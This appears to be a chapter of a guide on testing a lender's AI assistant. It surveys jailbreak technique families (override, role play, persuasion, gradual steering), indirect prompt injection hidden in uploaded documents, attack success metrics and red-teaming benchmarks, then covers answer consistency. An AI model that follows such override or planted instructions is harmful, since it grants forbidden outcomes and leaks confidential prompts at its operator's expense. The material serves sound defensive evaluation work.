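The tests described so far use requests from honest customers. Adversarial prompts imitate people who want the application to do something its owner has forbidden, such as recommending payment relief for someone who doesn't qualify. When a user types such a prompt directly, testers usually call it a jailbreak. Following a draft international standard, MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, accepts that nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, but developers can make them rarer and less harmful.

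The lender's test plan therefore allows attacks to succeed in up to 10 of the 200 cases (5%). That limit means little until the lender decides which cases to include and how many times to try each one.

### Goals and techniques

IMDA divides an adversarial prompt into an attack goal, which is the harmful result the attacker wants, and an attack technique, which is the way the attacker asks for it. Testers can pair one goal with many techniques, so they can lay out a suite as a grid with goals in the rows and techniques in the columns.

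The goals come from the organisation's own list of risks, but the techniques are much the same for every application. This table groups most of IMDA's examples into seven families.

| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Override | Tells the application to disregard its rules, or claims special authority |
| Role play | Places the request in a story or an imaginary situation |
| Disguise | Hides the request with odd spelling or a code, or splits it into pieces |
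| Persuasion | Appeals to sympathy, urgency or vanity |
| Overload | Buries the request in long or complicated material |
| Examples | Shows the model made-up cases in which it complied |
| Gradual steering | Begins with innocent questions and moves slowly towards the goal |

Other lists divide the techniques differently. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a paper based on a red-teaming challenge, also lists seven families, but they include impersonation and data poisoning.

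Whichever list testers choose, they need to apply it consistently. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) want every prompt to belong to exactly one category, so that two organisations would label it the same way. They also warn that well-known techniques such as role play tend to dominate informal collections. A system can then look robust because testers have tried little else.

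Suppose the lender chooses five goals and four techniques and writes ten cases for each combination, 200 in all. Of each ten, four are single messages in English (two easy and two harder), two are in other languages, two are conversations over several messages, and two are instructions hidden in a document. The table shows how many of the ten succeed.

| Attacker's goal | Override | Role play | Disguise | Persuasion |
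|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's details | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relief for someone who doesn't qualify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Investment advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The confidential system prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abusive or dangerous content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine attacks succeed, which is 4.5%, so the assistant passes. But persuasion attacks obtain undeserved relief half the time, and the lender should expect these most because a desperate customer needs no technical skill to plead. IMDA recommends weighting techniques by how often people are likely to use them. The lender should fix the weakness to persuasion before release, regardless of the average success rate.

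### Harmless requests that look suspicious

As in the accuracy test, testers include harmless requests that sound forbidden, so that an assistant can't pass by refusing everything. For example, the assistant should answer a customer who asks what personal details the lender holds about her, or how to recognise a caller who is pretending to work for the lender.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index built on this principle. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and both sets of requests are about the same types of harm. Refusals of harmful requests count for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties. The lender has less reason to favour refusals, since turning away a customer who needs relief is also a serious failure.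 The lender would do better to report the two rates separately and set a threshold for each.

Testers also need the harmless prompts when they fix a weakness. Some input filters score each message on how much it resembles an attack and block those that score above a cutoff. If an attack scored just below the cutoff, lowering the cutoff will stop it but may also block more messages from honest customers.

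### Instructions hidden in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the application will read, such as an uploaded file, an email or a web page, rather than typing them into the chat. A filter that checks only the user's message can miss them.

IMDA's method for testing this starts with a list of every outside source the application reads. Testers then plant instructions in a few harmless-looking documents and send ordinary requests that make the application open them. The application should treat the planted text as information about the document, never as a command. If testers can't reproduce the whole process, they can insert the text where the application would normally receive the document.

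The lender's assistant reads letters that customers upload as proof of lost income. In the bias test, it recommended relief for 10% of requests that didn't qualify, without any attack. Suppose testers attach clean letters to 100 such requests and it grants 10, then they plant an instruction in each letter and it grants 16. Reporting an attack success rate of 16% would be misleading, because most of those grants would probably have happened anyway. The testers should look at which requests got a different decision once the instruction was added, as in the test with customers' names. For the 200-case grid, the lender avoids the problem by choosing requests that the assistant refused every time in several ordinary runs.

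### Expanding a set of seed questions

Writing hundreds of adversarial prompts by hand is slow, so testers often write the goals themselves and use software to add the techniques. AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) describes one such test from the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Fourtitude.ai, which builds chatbots for businesses and public agencies in South-East Asia, worried that a model trained overseas might mishandle local sensitivities about race and religion. It wrote 68 seed questions on 34 high-risk topics. The testing firm AIDX then applied ten attack techniques to each question, producing 680 cases.

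AIDX also ran the plain seed questions, which showed how the chatbot behaved without any adversarial technique. It sent the same cases to the base model to find out what the application's safeguards added. The published results are disguised, so they don't show how safe the chatbot was.

The testers found the attack success rate hard to interpret without a comparison, such as another model or an earlier score. They also struggled to define a successful defence, because a refusal could be justified in one case and needlessly unhelpful in another. The right answer sometimes depended on a country's laws and customs.

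Once the seeds were ready, the first run took only a day. But the 680 prompts built from those 68 seeds cover only 34 topics, so if Fourtitude had left out a topic, none of the ten techniques would have added it.

### Public prompt sets and custom ones

A lender could instead download a set of attacks. Advai began this way when it tested CheckMate, the WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. It used the public prompts described earlier and 50 of its own. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that such ready-made sets did not strongly indicate how robust the application was overall.

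One reason is that CheckMate's most dangerous failure is telling someone a scam is genuine, and public sets contain few attempts to cause that. IMDA also points out that PINT, the larger of the two public sets, is meant to test whether filters can detect attacks, not whether an attack on the whole application works.

Advai's experts wrote 386 prompts targeting three failures: harmful content, a wrong verdict, and a service too overloaded to reply. They then used language models to create 380 variations on those prompts to estimate how often each weakness appeared. With repeats, these came to 1,112 queries. Building the system that generated them took 16 hours, and human evaluation took 115.

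CheckMate withstood many kinds of attack, which AI Verify Foundation credits more to the application's design than to its choice of model. The application accepts a narrow range of inputs, checks inputs and outputs separately, and handles each message in a single exchange. A scam message distorted enough that the model fails to recognise it may also no longer fool the person who receives it, a difficulty for scammers that a test of the model alone would miss.

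### The same attacks in another language

AI Verify Foundation's *Multilingual Internal Knowledge Bot* (2025) describes a manufacturer's chatbot that answered employees' questions about products in English and Chinese. The manufacturer worried about leaks of confidential specifications. The testing platform Vulcan ran more than 800 cases in each language, using 28 attack strategies in all. A model then graded whether the chatbot had given the attacker what each case was designed to obtain.

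Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese as in English. The chatbot sometimes refused a request in English but granted it in Chinese. The case study recommends making the safety training and policies consistent across languages.

It doesn't give the two success rates. "Nearly double" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, which would call for very different responses. The chatbot also used a small model, Mistral 7B, with an enlarged Chinese vocabulary, so other models may have a smaller gap or none. Still, the lender can't assume that safeguards tested in English will work for customers who write in another language. It should translate some of its English cases, keeping the goal and technique the same, so that any difference in results comes from the language. Vulcan has since tested *Jingjai*, an assistant for insurance staff, in Thai as well as English.

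### AILuminate

MLCommons' two AILuminate benchmarks are the best-known public benchmarks that separate goals from techniques. The safety benchmark tests goals without attack techniques. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and unqualified professional advice. According to AIwire (2024), none of the tested models had advance access to the prompts or to the model that graded the answers.

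For version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons first sent each text system 1,200 prompts from a public sample of the safety benchmark, as an ordinary user might. It then altered the prompts using known jailbreak techniques, sent them to the same system and graded the answers on the same scale. Goel, Parrish and colleagues, in *AILuminate Security*, call the drop in safety between the two rounds the Resilience Gap.

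The scale has five grades, from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives these results for 39 systems:

| Change in grade under attack | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One grade lower | 29 |
| Two grades lower | 6 |

MLCommons says elsewhere that no system's jailbreak score equalled its safety rating, so the four systems that kept their grade probably became slightly less safe, but not by enough to lower the grade.

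None of the 39 systems was graded higher than Good under attack. MLCommons grades systems against a reference system, and a system graded Good gives unsafe answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts, so it could fail on more than one hostile prompt in five. The results don't name the systems, so a lender can't use them to choose a model, but they are good evidence that a safety score from ordinary prompts overstates how safe a system is under attack.

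IMDA expected version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in 2026, but it does not appear to have been released. In February, MLCommons (2026) published version 0.7, which it described as a method for classifying and selecting attacks and "not a Benchmark release". Maple and colleagues withheld comparative results because graders can be reliable for some attack techniques but not others, which could make the scores misleading. In mid-year, MLCommons still described version 0.5 as a draft.

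Version 1.0 would cover only part of what the lender needs. The method in version 0.7 applies to single messages and leaves out conversations, attacks in several languages and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Those make up more than half of the lender's grid.

### Attack success, graded success and damage to the task

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial test cases in which the attacker's stated goal was reached:

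$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the attack succeeded}}{\text{all attack cases}} = \frac{9}{200} = 4.5\%$$

This is easy to understand, but it treats a near miss as a complete failure. IMDA also describes a graded measure, the attack success value, which reflects how closely the output matches the attacker's aim. Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to recommend three months' relief and it recommends one. The lender might count this as half a success. If 12 of the 191 failed attacks were half successes, the graded figure would be

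$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 12 \times 0.5}{200} = 7.5\%$$

Graded scores need clearer instructions, because two graders may disagree about what counts as a partial success. IMDA advises keeping the scale as simple as possible.

Neither measure shows how much an attack achieved or how many people could repeat it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, has proposed a severity scale similar to the one security teams use for software flaws. The scale is based on what the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. By that standard, a simple message that gets relief for anyone who copies it is worse for the lender than a long conversation that extracts one line of the system prompt.

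An attack can also do harm without succeeding. Task performance under attack measures how well the application still does its proper job. Suppose the assistant makes the right recommendation for 90% of requests when the letters are clean and 83% of the same requests when the letters contain planted instructions, but the attacker gets the intended result in only 2%. At least five points of that seven-point drop come from errors other than the one the attacker intended, which an attack success rate would not count.

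### The number of attempts

A real attacker can try again. If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attack has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$, so someone who spent an afternoon making that many attempts would probably succeed.

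Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports its rates per attempt. In the company's November 2026 public competition, which included 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the model that was hardest to break and 11.4% against the easiest. The table applies the formula to those two rates and to the 2% in the example.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
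| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 11.4% | 70% | 99.8% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a 2% rate means that two prompts in a hundred always work and the rest never do, repeating any of the other 98 won't help. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed much more often than the formula predicts.

Success also seems to depend heavily on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. That is an average of more than 1,200 attempts each, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. Yet all the successes came from 1,179 people, about one in four, though many of the others may have given up early.

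A report should therefore say how many times testers tried each case, how many messages an attempt could contain, and whether one success was enough for the case to count. The lender's plan doesn't specify any of this. If the lender tries each case once, its 5% limit applies to the average success rate of a single attempt. The limit is much stricter if the lender tries each case ten times and counts the case when any attempt succeeds.

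In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measures a model's security by estimating how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would spend to find a reusable jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as reusable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

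### Why rates from different suites are rarely comparable

A success rate depends on the mix of cases as well as on the system. In the lender's grid, persuasion works in 6 of 50 cases, role play in 2, override in 1 and disguise in none. With 80 persuasion cases and 40 of each other kind, the same rates would produce 12 successes instead of 9, and the same assistant would fail with a success rate of 6%.

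The number of messages can matter even more. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two tests also ranked the models differently, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). A lender that chose a model by its single-message score might therefore pick one that does badly in the conversations customers will have with it.

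The attacks in two suites may also have different goals. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to break GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time when the attack seeks help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time when it seeks help with biological weapons.

Test conditions can also differ. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs freely downloadable models without separate safety filters, because a determined attacker could do the same. This is sensible for studying misuse, but a lender that adds its own filters to a downloaded model would get a different result.

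The safest way to compare two systems is to use the same cases, number of attempts and grading method for both. The lender would most naturally compare its assistant with the previous version and the base model.

### Fixed suites and adaptive red teaming

Like other benchmarks, a fixed suite becomes less informative as developers tune their systems to it, and attackers keep inventing new techniques. Updating the suite helps but makes results harder to compare over time. Maple and colleagues point out that an apparent improvement may then come from the new mix of attacks rather than from better defences.

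Adaptive red teaming can find weaknesses that a fixed suite misses, including combinations of techniques that nobody thought to put in the grid. In automated versions, one language model writes an attack, a grader scores the reply, and the first model revises the attack and tries again. The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot used this method, which AI Verify Foundation (2025) contrasts with static testing.

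People are still valuable for finding new attacks. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes competitions to develop them as a unique way to assess security, and Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to collect attacks for its tests. FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker, but for some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many reusable jailbreaks.

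Adaptive results are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill, time and budget. One team may break an assistant in an hour while another fails to break the same assistant in a week. A test that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor, because a model that passes has resisted only the attacks in the test.

Vulcan's automated attacks sent the manufacturer's chatbot so many requests that they exceeded the limit meant to stop hostile traffic, and the connection shut down for a while. The lender should warn its security staff before the test and agree on a rate of requests.

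The lender can use its 200 fixed cases to compare versions and have red teamers spend several days attacking each major release. When the red teamers find a new weakness, the testers turn it into cases for the next suite. The testers report the old and new cases separately at first, since adding attacks that are known to work will raise the attack success rate even if the assistant is no worse.

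## How is consistency across repeated and reworded inputs measured?

Under the lender's test plan, testers send each of 100 relief requests to the assistant ten times, five times as written and once in each of five other wordings. A request passes if all ten recommendations agree. This rule tests two properties, which usually have different causes. Repeat consistency is agreement among answers to the same input run several times, and paraphrase consistency is agreement among answers to different wordings of the same question.

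Testers can also check whether answers stay the same when the format changes, such as a date written as "2026-04-03" instead of "3 April", or when the options are reordered, such as telling the assistant to reply "refuse or grant" instead of "grant or refuse". The facts of the case stay the same in all these tests. Changing the customer's name or age tests for bias, though testers compare the answers in much the same way.

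An assistant can be consistent when an input is repeated but inconsistent when it is reworded. For example, it might refuse a request every time a customer sends it word for word, but grant the same request every time she rewords it.

### Why identical inputs can produce different answers

Most variation between runs comes from the random sampling of tokens, which temperature controls. At a temperature of zero, the model doesn't sample randomly, so the remaining variation must come from changes in the tokens' scores.

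Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but calculating $10^{20} - 10^{20}$ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add the numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the lender's customer may get a different answer at a busy time of day, even though other people's messages don't affect the content of hers.

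The changes in the scores are tiny, but they can swap two tokens that are almost tied for first place. The rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

In an experiment published in September 2025, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference wouldn't matter to a reader, but in a relief recommendation the near-tie between possible next words might be between "grant" and "refuse".

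The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, adopted the same approach.

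The lender can use such software only if it runs the model itself or its hosting company offers the option. Even then, the software improves consistency only when the same input is repeated. A reworded question is a new input, and the model may consistently answer it differently from the original.

### Writing rewordings that keep the meaning

A reworded question is a fair test of consistency only if the correct answer stays the same. For example, "I lost my job last week" can become "I was made redundant a few days ago". But "I've been out of work for a while" changes the length of unemployment, which the relief policy may depend on, so a different recommendation could be correct.

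Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a language model to write several rewordings of each question, then filtered them in two ways. The first filter removed rewordings that were too similar to the original, meaning that the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter question was 0.8 or more. For example, it would reject "How long may I pause my loan payments?" as a rewording of "How long can I pause my loan payments?" because the two share seven of their eight words, a ratio of 0.875.

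The second kind of filter checked the meaning. A language model judged whether both questions asked for exactly the same information. A smaller model then checked for entailment in both directions, so everything stated or asked in each question had to follow from the other. Checking only one direction would miss a rewording that had dropped a condition. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks 92–98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

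Even a few rewordings that change a question's meaning can affect many questions. If 4% of rewordings changed the meaning and each question had five, nearly one question in five would have at least one such rewording. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis with a stricter check by several judges, and their conclusions didn't change.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each reword a set of multiple-choice questions. They could see the options and the correct answer, which helped them keep the meaning, but could change only the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later had the highest consistency scores of the ten models Choi tested, but it may have had an advantage because it had written a third of the wordings. The lender should avoid having the same model write the rewordings and answer them.

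Rewordings that pass such filters are tidier than real messages, and Faghih and colleagues expect real users' wording to cause at least as much inconsistency. The lender can look for real rewordings among the customer messages it collected for the accuracy test, and have staff confirm which ones are the same request.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

Recommendations are easy to compare. The lender can require the assistant to end each one with "grant" or "refuse", and a program can compare those words. For numbers, the program must first convert them to the same format, so that "0.25" and "1/4" count as the same answer.

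Testers can group free-text explanations by meaning. The first answer starts a group. A model then compares each later answer with the existing groups and adds it to one if the new and existing answers entail each other. "Up to three months" and "no more than three months" belong together. "Up to three months, and interest continues" entails both, but neither entails it, so it starts a new group. Whether this counts as a disagreement depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who only want to know whether the time limit is stable should extract the limit from each answer before comparing.

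Semantic entropy summarises the groups in one number. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, a simple version is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups with different meanings. Five answers that split four to one have an entropy of 0.72, whether the four are right or wrong. The lender can therefore use semantic entropy as a sign of uncertainty in the assistant's answers, but not to detect an error that the assistant repeats every time.

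### One question, four wordings and twenty answers

Suppose the lender's testers take the question "How long can I pause my loan payments?", write three other wordings of it, and run all four versions five times each. The correct answer is three months, and every wrong answer the assistant gives is six months.

| Wording | "Three months" | "Six months" | Matching pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
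| How long can I pause my loan payments? | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| What's the longest break I can take from paying my loan? | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| if i stop paying my loan for a bit how long have i got | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| What is the maximum payment holiday on a loan? | 1 | 4 | 6 of 10 |

Accuracy is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match. Five runs make ten pairs, and when four of the five answers match, they account for six of those pairs. The mean repeat agreement is

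$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6}{4} = 0.80$$

To get the agreement across wordings, the testers compare each answer with all the answers to a different wording. If shares $p$ and $q$ of the answers to two wordings are correct, and there is only one wrong answer, the share of matching pairs is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

For the last two wordings this is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. Averaging over all six combinations of wordings gives

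$$\frac{1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.32}{6} \approx 0.55$$

If the wording made no difference and every answer had the same 75% chance of being correct, agreement within a wording and across wordings would both be about 0.63. The answers agree more often than that within a wording and less often across wordings, which suggests that the wording is the main problem. The testers might find that "payment holiday" is a term from the mortgage policy, which allows six months, so the search step retrieves the wrong document. Adding the term to the loan policy would fix this, but lowering the temperature wouldn't.

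The same twenty answers give several other measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Rewordings whose most common answer differs from the original's | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Worst-wording accuracy | Accuracy on the wording with the lowest score | 20% |
| pass^2 | Chance that two tries at the same wording are both correct | 0.65 |
| pass^5 | Chance that five tries at the same wording are all correct | 0.50 |

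The last two are examples of pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ tries succeed. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. If $c$ of $n$ runs were correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For two tries, pass^k is 6/10 for the third wording and 0 for the fourth, which had only one correct run. The average over the four wordings is 0.65. The fourth wording still has a pairwise agreement of 0.6, because runs that repeat the same mistake count as agreeing but do not count toward pass^k.

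A similar measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. It suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that must pass a test. Pass^k is more useful to the lender because a customer who asks about a payment pause gets one answer and usually can't tell whether it is right.

The lender's rule that all ten recommendations must agree is strict in the same way. If each recommendation had an independent 1% chance of differing from the usual one, only about 90% of requests would get ten matching recommendations, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. To reach the 95% threshold, the lender needs to reduce that chance to about 0.5%. At that rate, about 1% of the pairs in the bias test would differ by chance, within the plan's 2% limit.

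Because the plan calls for only one run of each rewording, testers can't tell whether a single differing recommendation came from the wording or from chance. The plan works as a first screen, after which testers can run every wording of each failed request five times, as in the example.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

In 2021, before language models were in wide use, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements that word the same facts in different ways, and found that models often filled in the blanks inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues later showed that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

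Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions with free-text answers. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The majority answer is the most common answer across all the wordings of a question.

| Test | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy of majority answer | Original and majority differ | Results conflict across wordings |
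|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Almost one in seven of GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA changed, but its accuracy barely did, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The clearest case was Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9% by either method, yet 23% of the questions had a different result.

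These figures count changes in how answers were graded, so they can miss changes in the answers themselves. On the two factual tests, each answer counted as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" counted as a conflict. For the maths tests, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers and found further variation.

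They used deterministic settings so they could attribute the differences to wording. The Thinking Machines experiment suggests that some of the variation in models hosted by their developers may have come from the servers instead. Running each wording several times would separate the two causes, as in the lender's example.

Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model answered a question correctly under every wording and how often it did so under at least one. Accuracy on the original wording fell between the two. In some cases, a model could correctly answer an extra 30% of the questions under at least one other wording. A standard benchmark score therefore measures accuracy on the benchmark's own wording, and a customer who words questions differently may get different results. Most of the 13 models are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

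### Repeated runs of agents

Inconsistency can do more harm when a system takes actions than when it only answers questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs and denies it in the other two. If two customers in the same position got different decisions, the airline could face complaints and legal trouble.

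They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that involve web browsing and files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it, and tried five rewordings of each.

They calculate outcome consistency from the share of successful runs, $\hat p$:

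$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 if all the runs succeed or all of them fail. If the refund agent's three approvals were right and its two denials wrong, its score would be 0.04. A small number of runs slightly inflates the score. A system that decided by tossing a coin would average 0.2 across sets of five runs, because some sets come out all or nearly all the same way.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to use the same kinds of actions each time, but in a different order. This would make it harder for the lender's staff to trace how the assistant reached a recommendation.

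Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, tested six versions of Qwen 3 and found that larger models were more consistent when the wording changed. Letting a model reason before answering also helped. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns repeated runs of long tasks rather than rewordings of short questions. A lender that chooses a larger model to cope with varied wording should still check that it gives consistent results when the same task is repeated.

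Rabanser and colleagues also tested changes of format, such as different date formats and renamed data fields. These changes, and simulated technical faults, had little effect on most models. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, although the latest models showed modest improvements. The researchers measured this effect by dividing accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the original, with the result capped at 1. Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss changes that cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B would score 1 on TruthfulQA, even though its results changed on 23% of the questions.

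Some of the same researchers also wrote Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST's draft presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement and that evaluators report how much each task's results vary. The lender would need those per-task results to find out whether a model always fails on the same requests.

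### XParaCon and consistent errors

Choi's RoParQ tests changes in wording and option order together. Each multiple-choice question has three wordings, and each wording appears with its options in eight different orders. The model's accuracy on a wording is the share of those eight orders in which it picks the right option.

Choi then calculates the standard deviation $s_i$ of the three accuracies for each question $i$, which measures how much they spread around their average. The XParaCon score for $n$ questions is

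$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

A higher score is better, and each additional point means the average spread is half as large. In the lender's example, the accuracies of 100%, 100%, 80% and 20% have a standard deviation of about 0.33, which would give a score of 1.6. The table shows some of Choi's results on maths questions.

| Model | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average spread |
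|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.9% | 5.16 | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.4% | 3.76 | 7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 34.4% | 2.73 | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 1.92 | 26 points |

Mistral 7B scored as more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B, even though it answered only about a third of the questions correctly and Llama answered about three quarters correctly. This is partly because Choi limited RoParQ to questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in every option order for only one or two of the three wordings, so that model was bound to score badly on consistency.

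The formula also gives good scores to models that are equally inaccurate on every wording. A model that picked one of five options at random each time would score about 3, better than both of these small models, because its accuracy would be close to 20% whatever the wording.

Scores based only on accuracy also don't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer each time, an earlier criticism that *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports. If the lender's assistant had given four different wrong answers to the "payment holiday" question instead of saying "six months" four times, its accuracy would be the same, but its agreement on that wording would fall from 0.6 to 0.

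When the assistant repeats the same wrong answer, the cause is often a single document or instruction, while scattered wrong answers suggest that the model is guessing. Because the assistant can be consistently wrong, the lender should report agreement next to accuracy and never release the assistant because of agreement alone.

### Similar text and different decisions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a high degree of similarity between answers and treat it as a fault. They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using one list of numbers for each answer, whereas BERTScore uses one list for each word.

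In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared time to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. Answers to reworded requests still shared whole phrases.

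This study measured something different from what Faghih and colleagues measured, so its results may not be as reassuring as they look next to theirs. "We can grant your request for a three-month pause" and "We can't grant your request for a three-month pause" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their similarity score may be high even though the decisions are opposite. The lender can use text similarity to check whether the assistant keeps to the same style and topics, but it has to compare the decisions to check whether the recommendations are consistent.

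A request for a metaphor has no right answer, so people who ask for one several times usually want variety. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about brainstorming, where an agent that always produced the same ideas would be consistent but not very useful. Testers of creative products may therefore set a minimum level of variety across repeated responses.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a test of creativity, asks models to invent alien creatures and counts how many features differ from those of animals on Earth. Scores varied with the prompt's wording, so the benchmark averages them over six different prompts and 30 answers to each.

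The lender's assistant can express sympathy in many ways, but it should give customers in the same circumstances the same recommendation. A test that required identical text would fail the assistant for harmless differences in wording, such as "Queens, New York" versus "New York City".

### Should developers train models to be consistent?

A lender that finds inconsistent answers can first change how its application uses the model. Faghih and colleagues tested one such change, asking models to reword each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones. The lender would need to count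 both correct and wrong answers before adopting this method.

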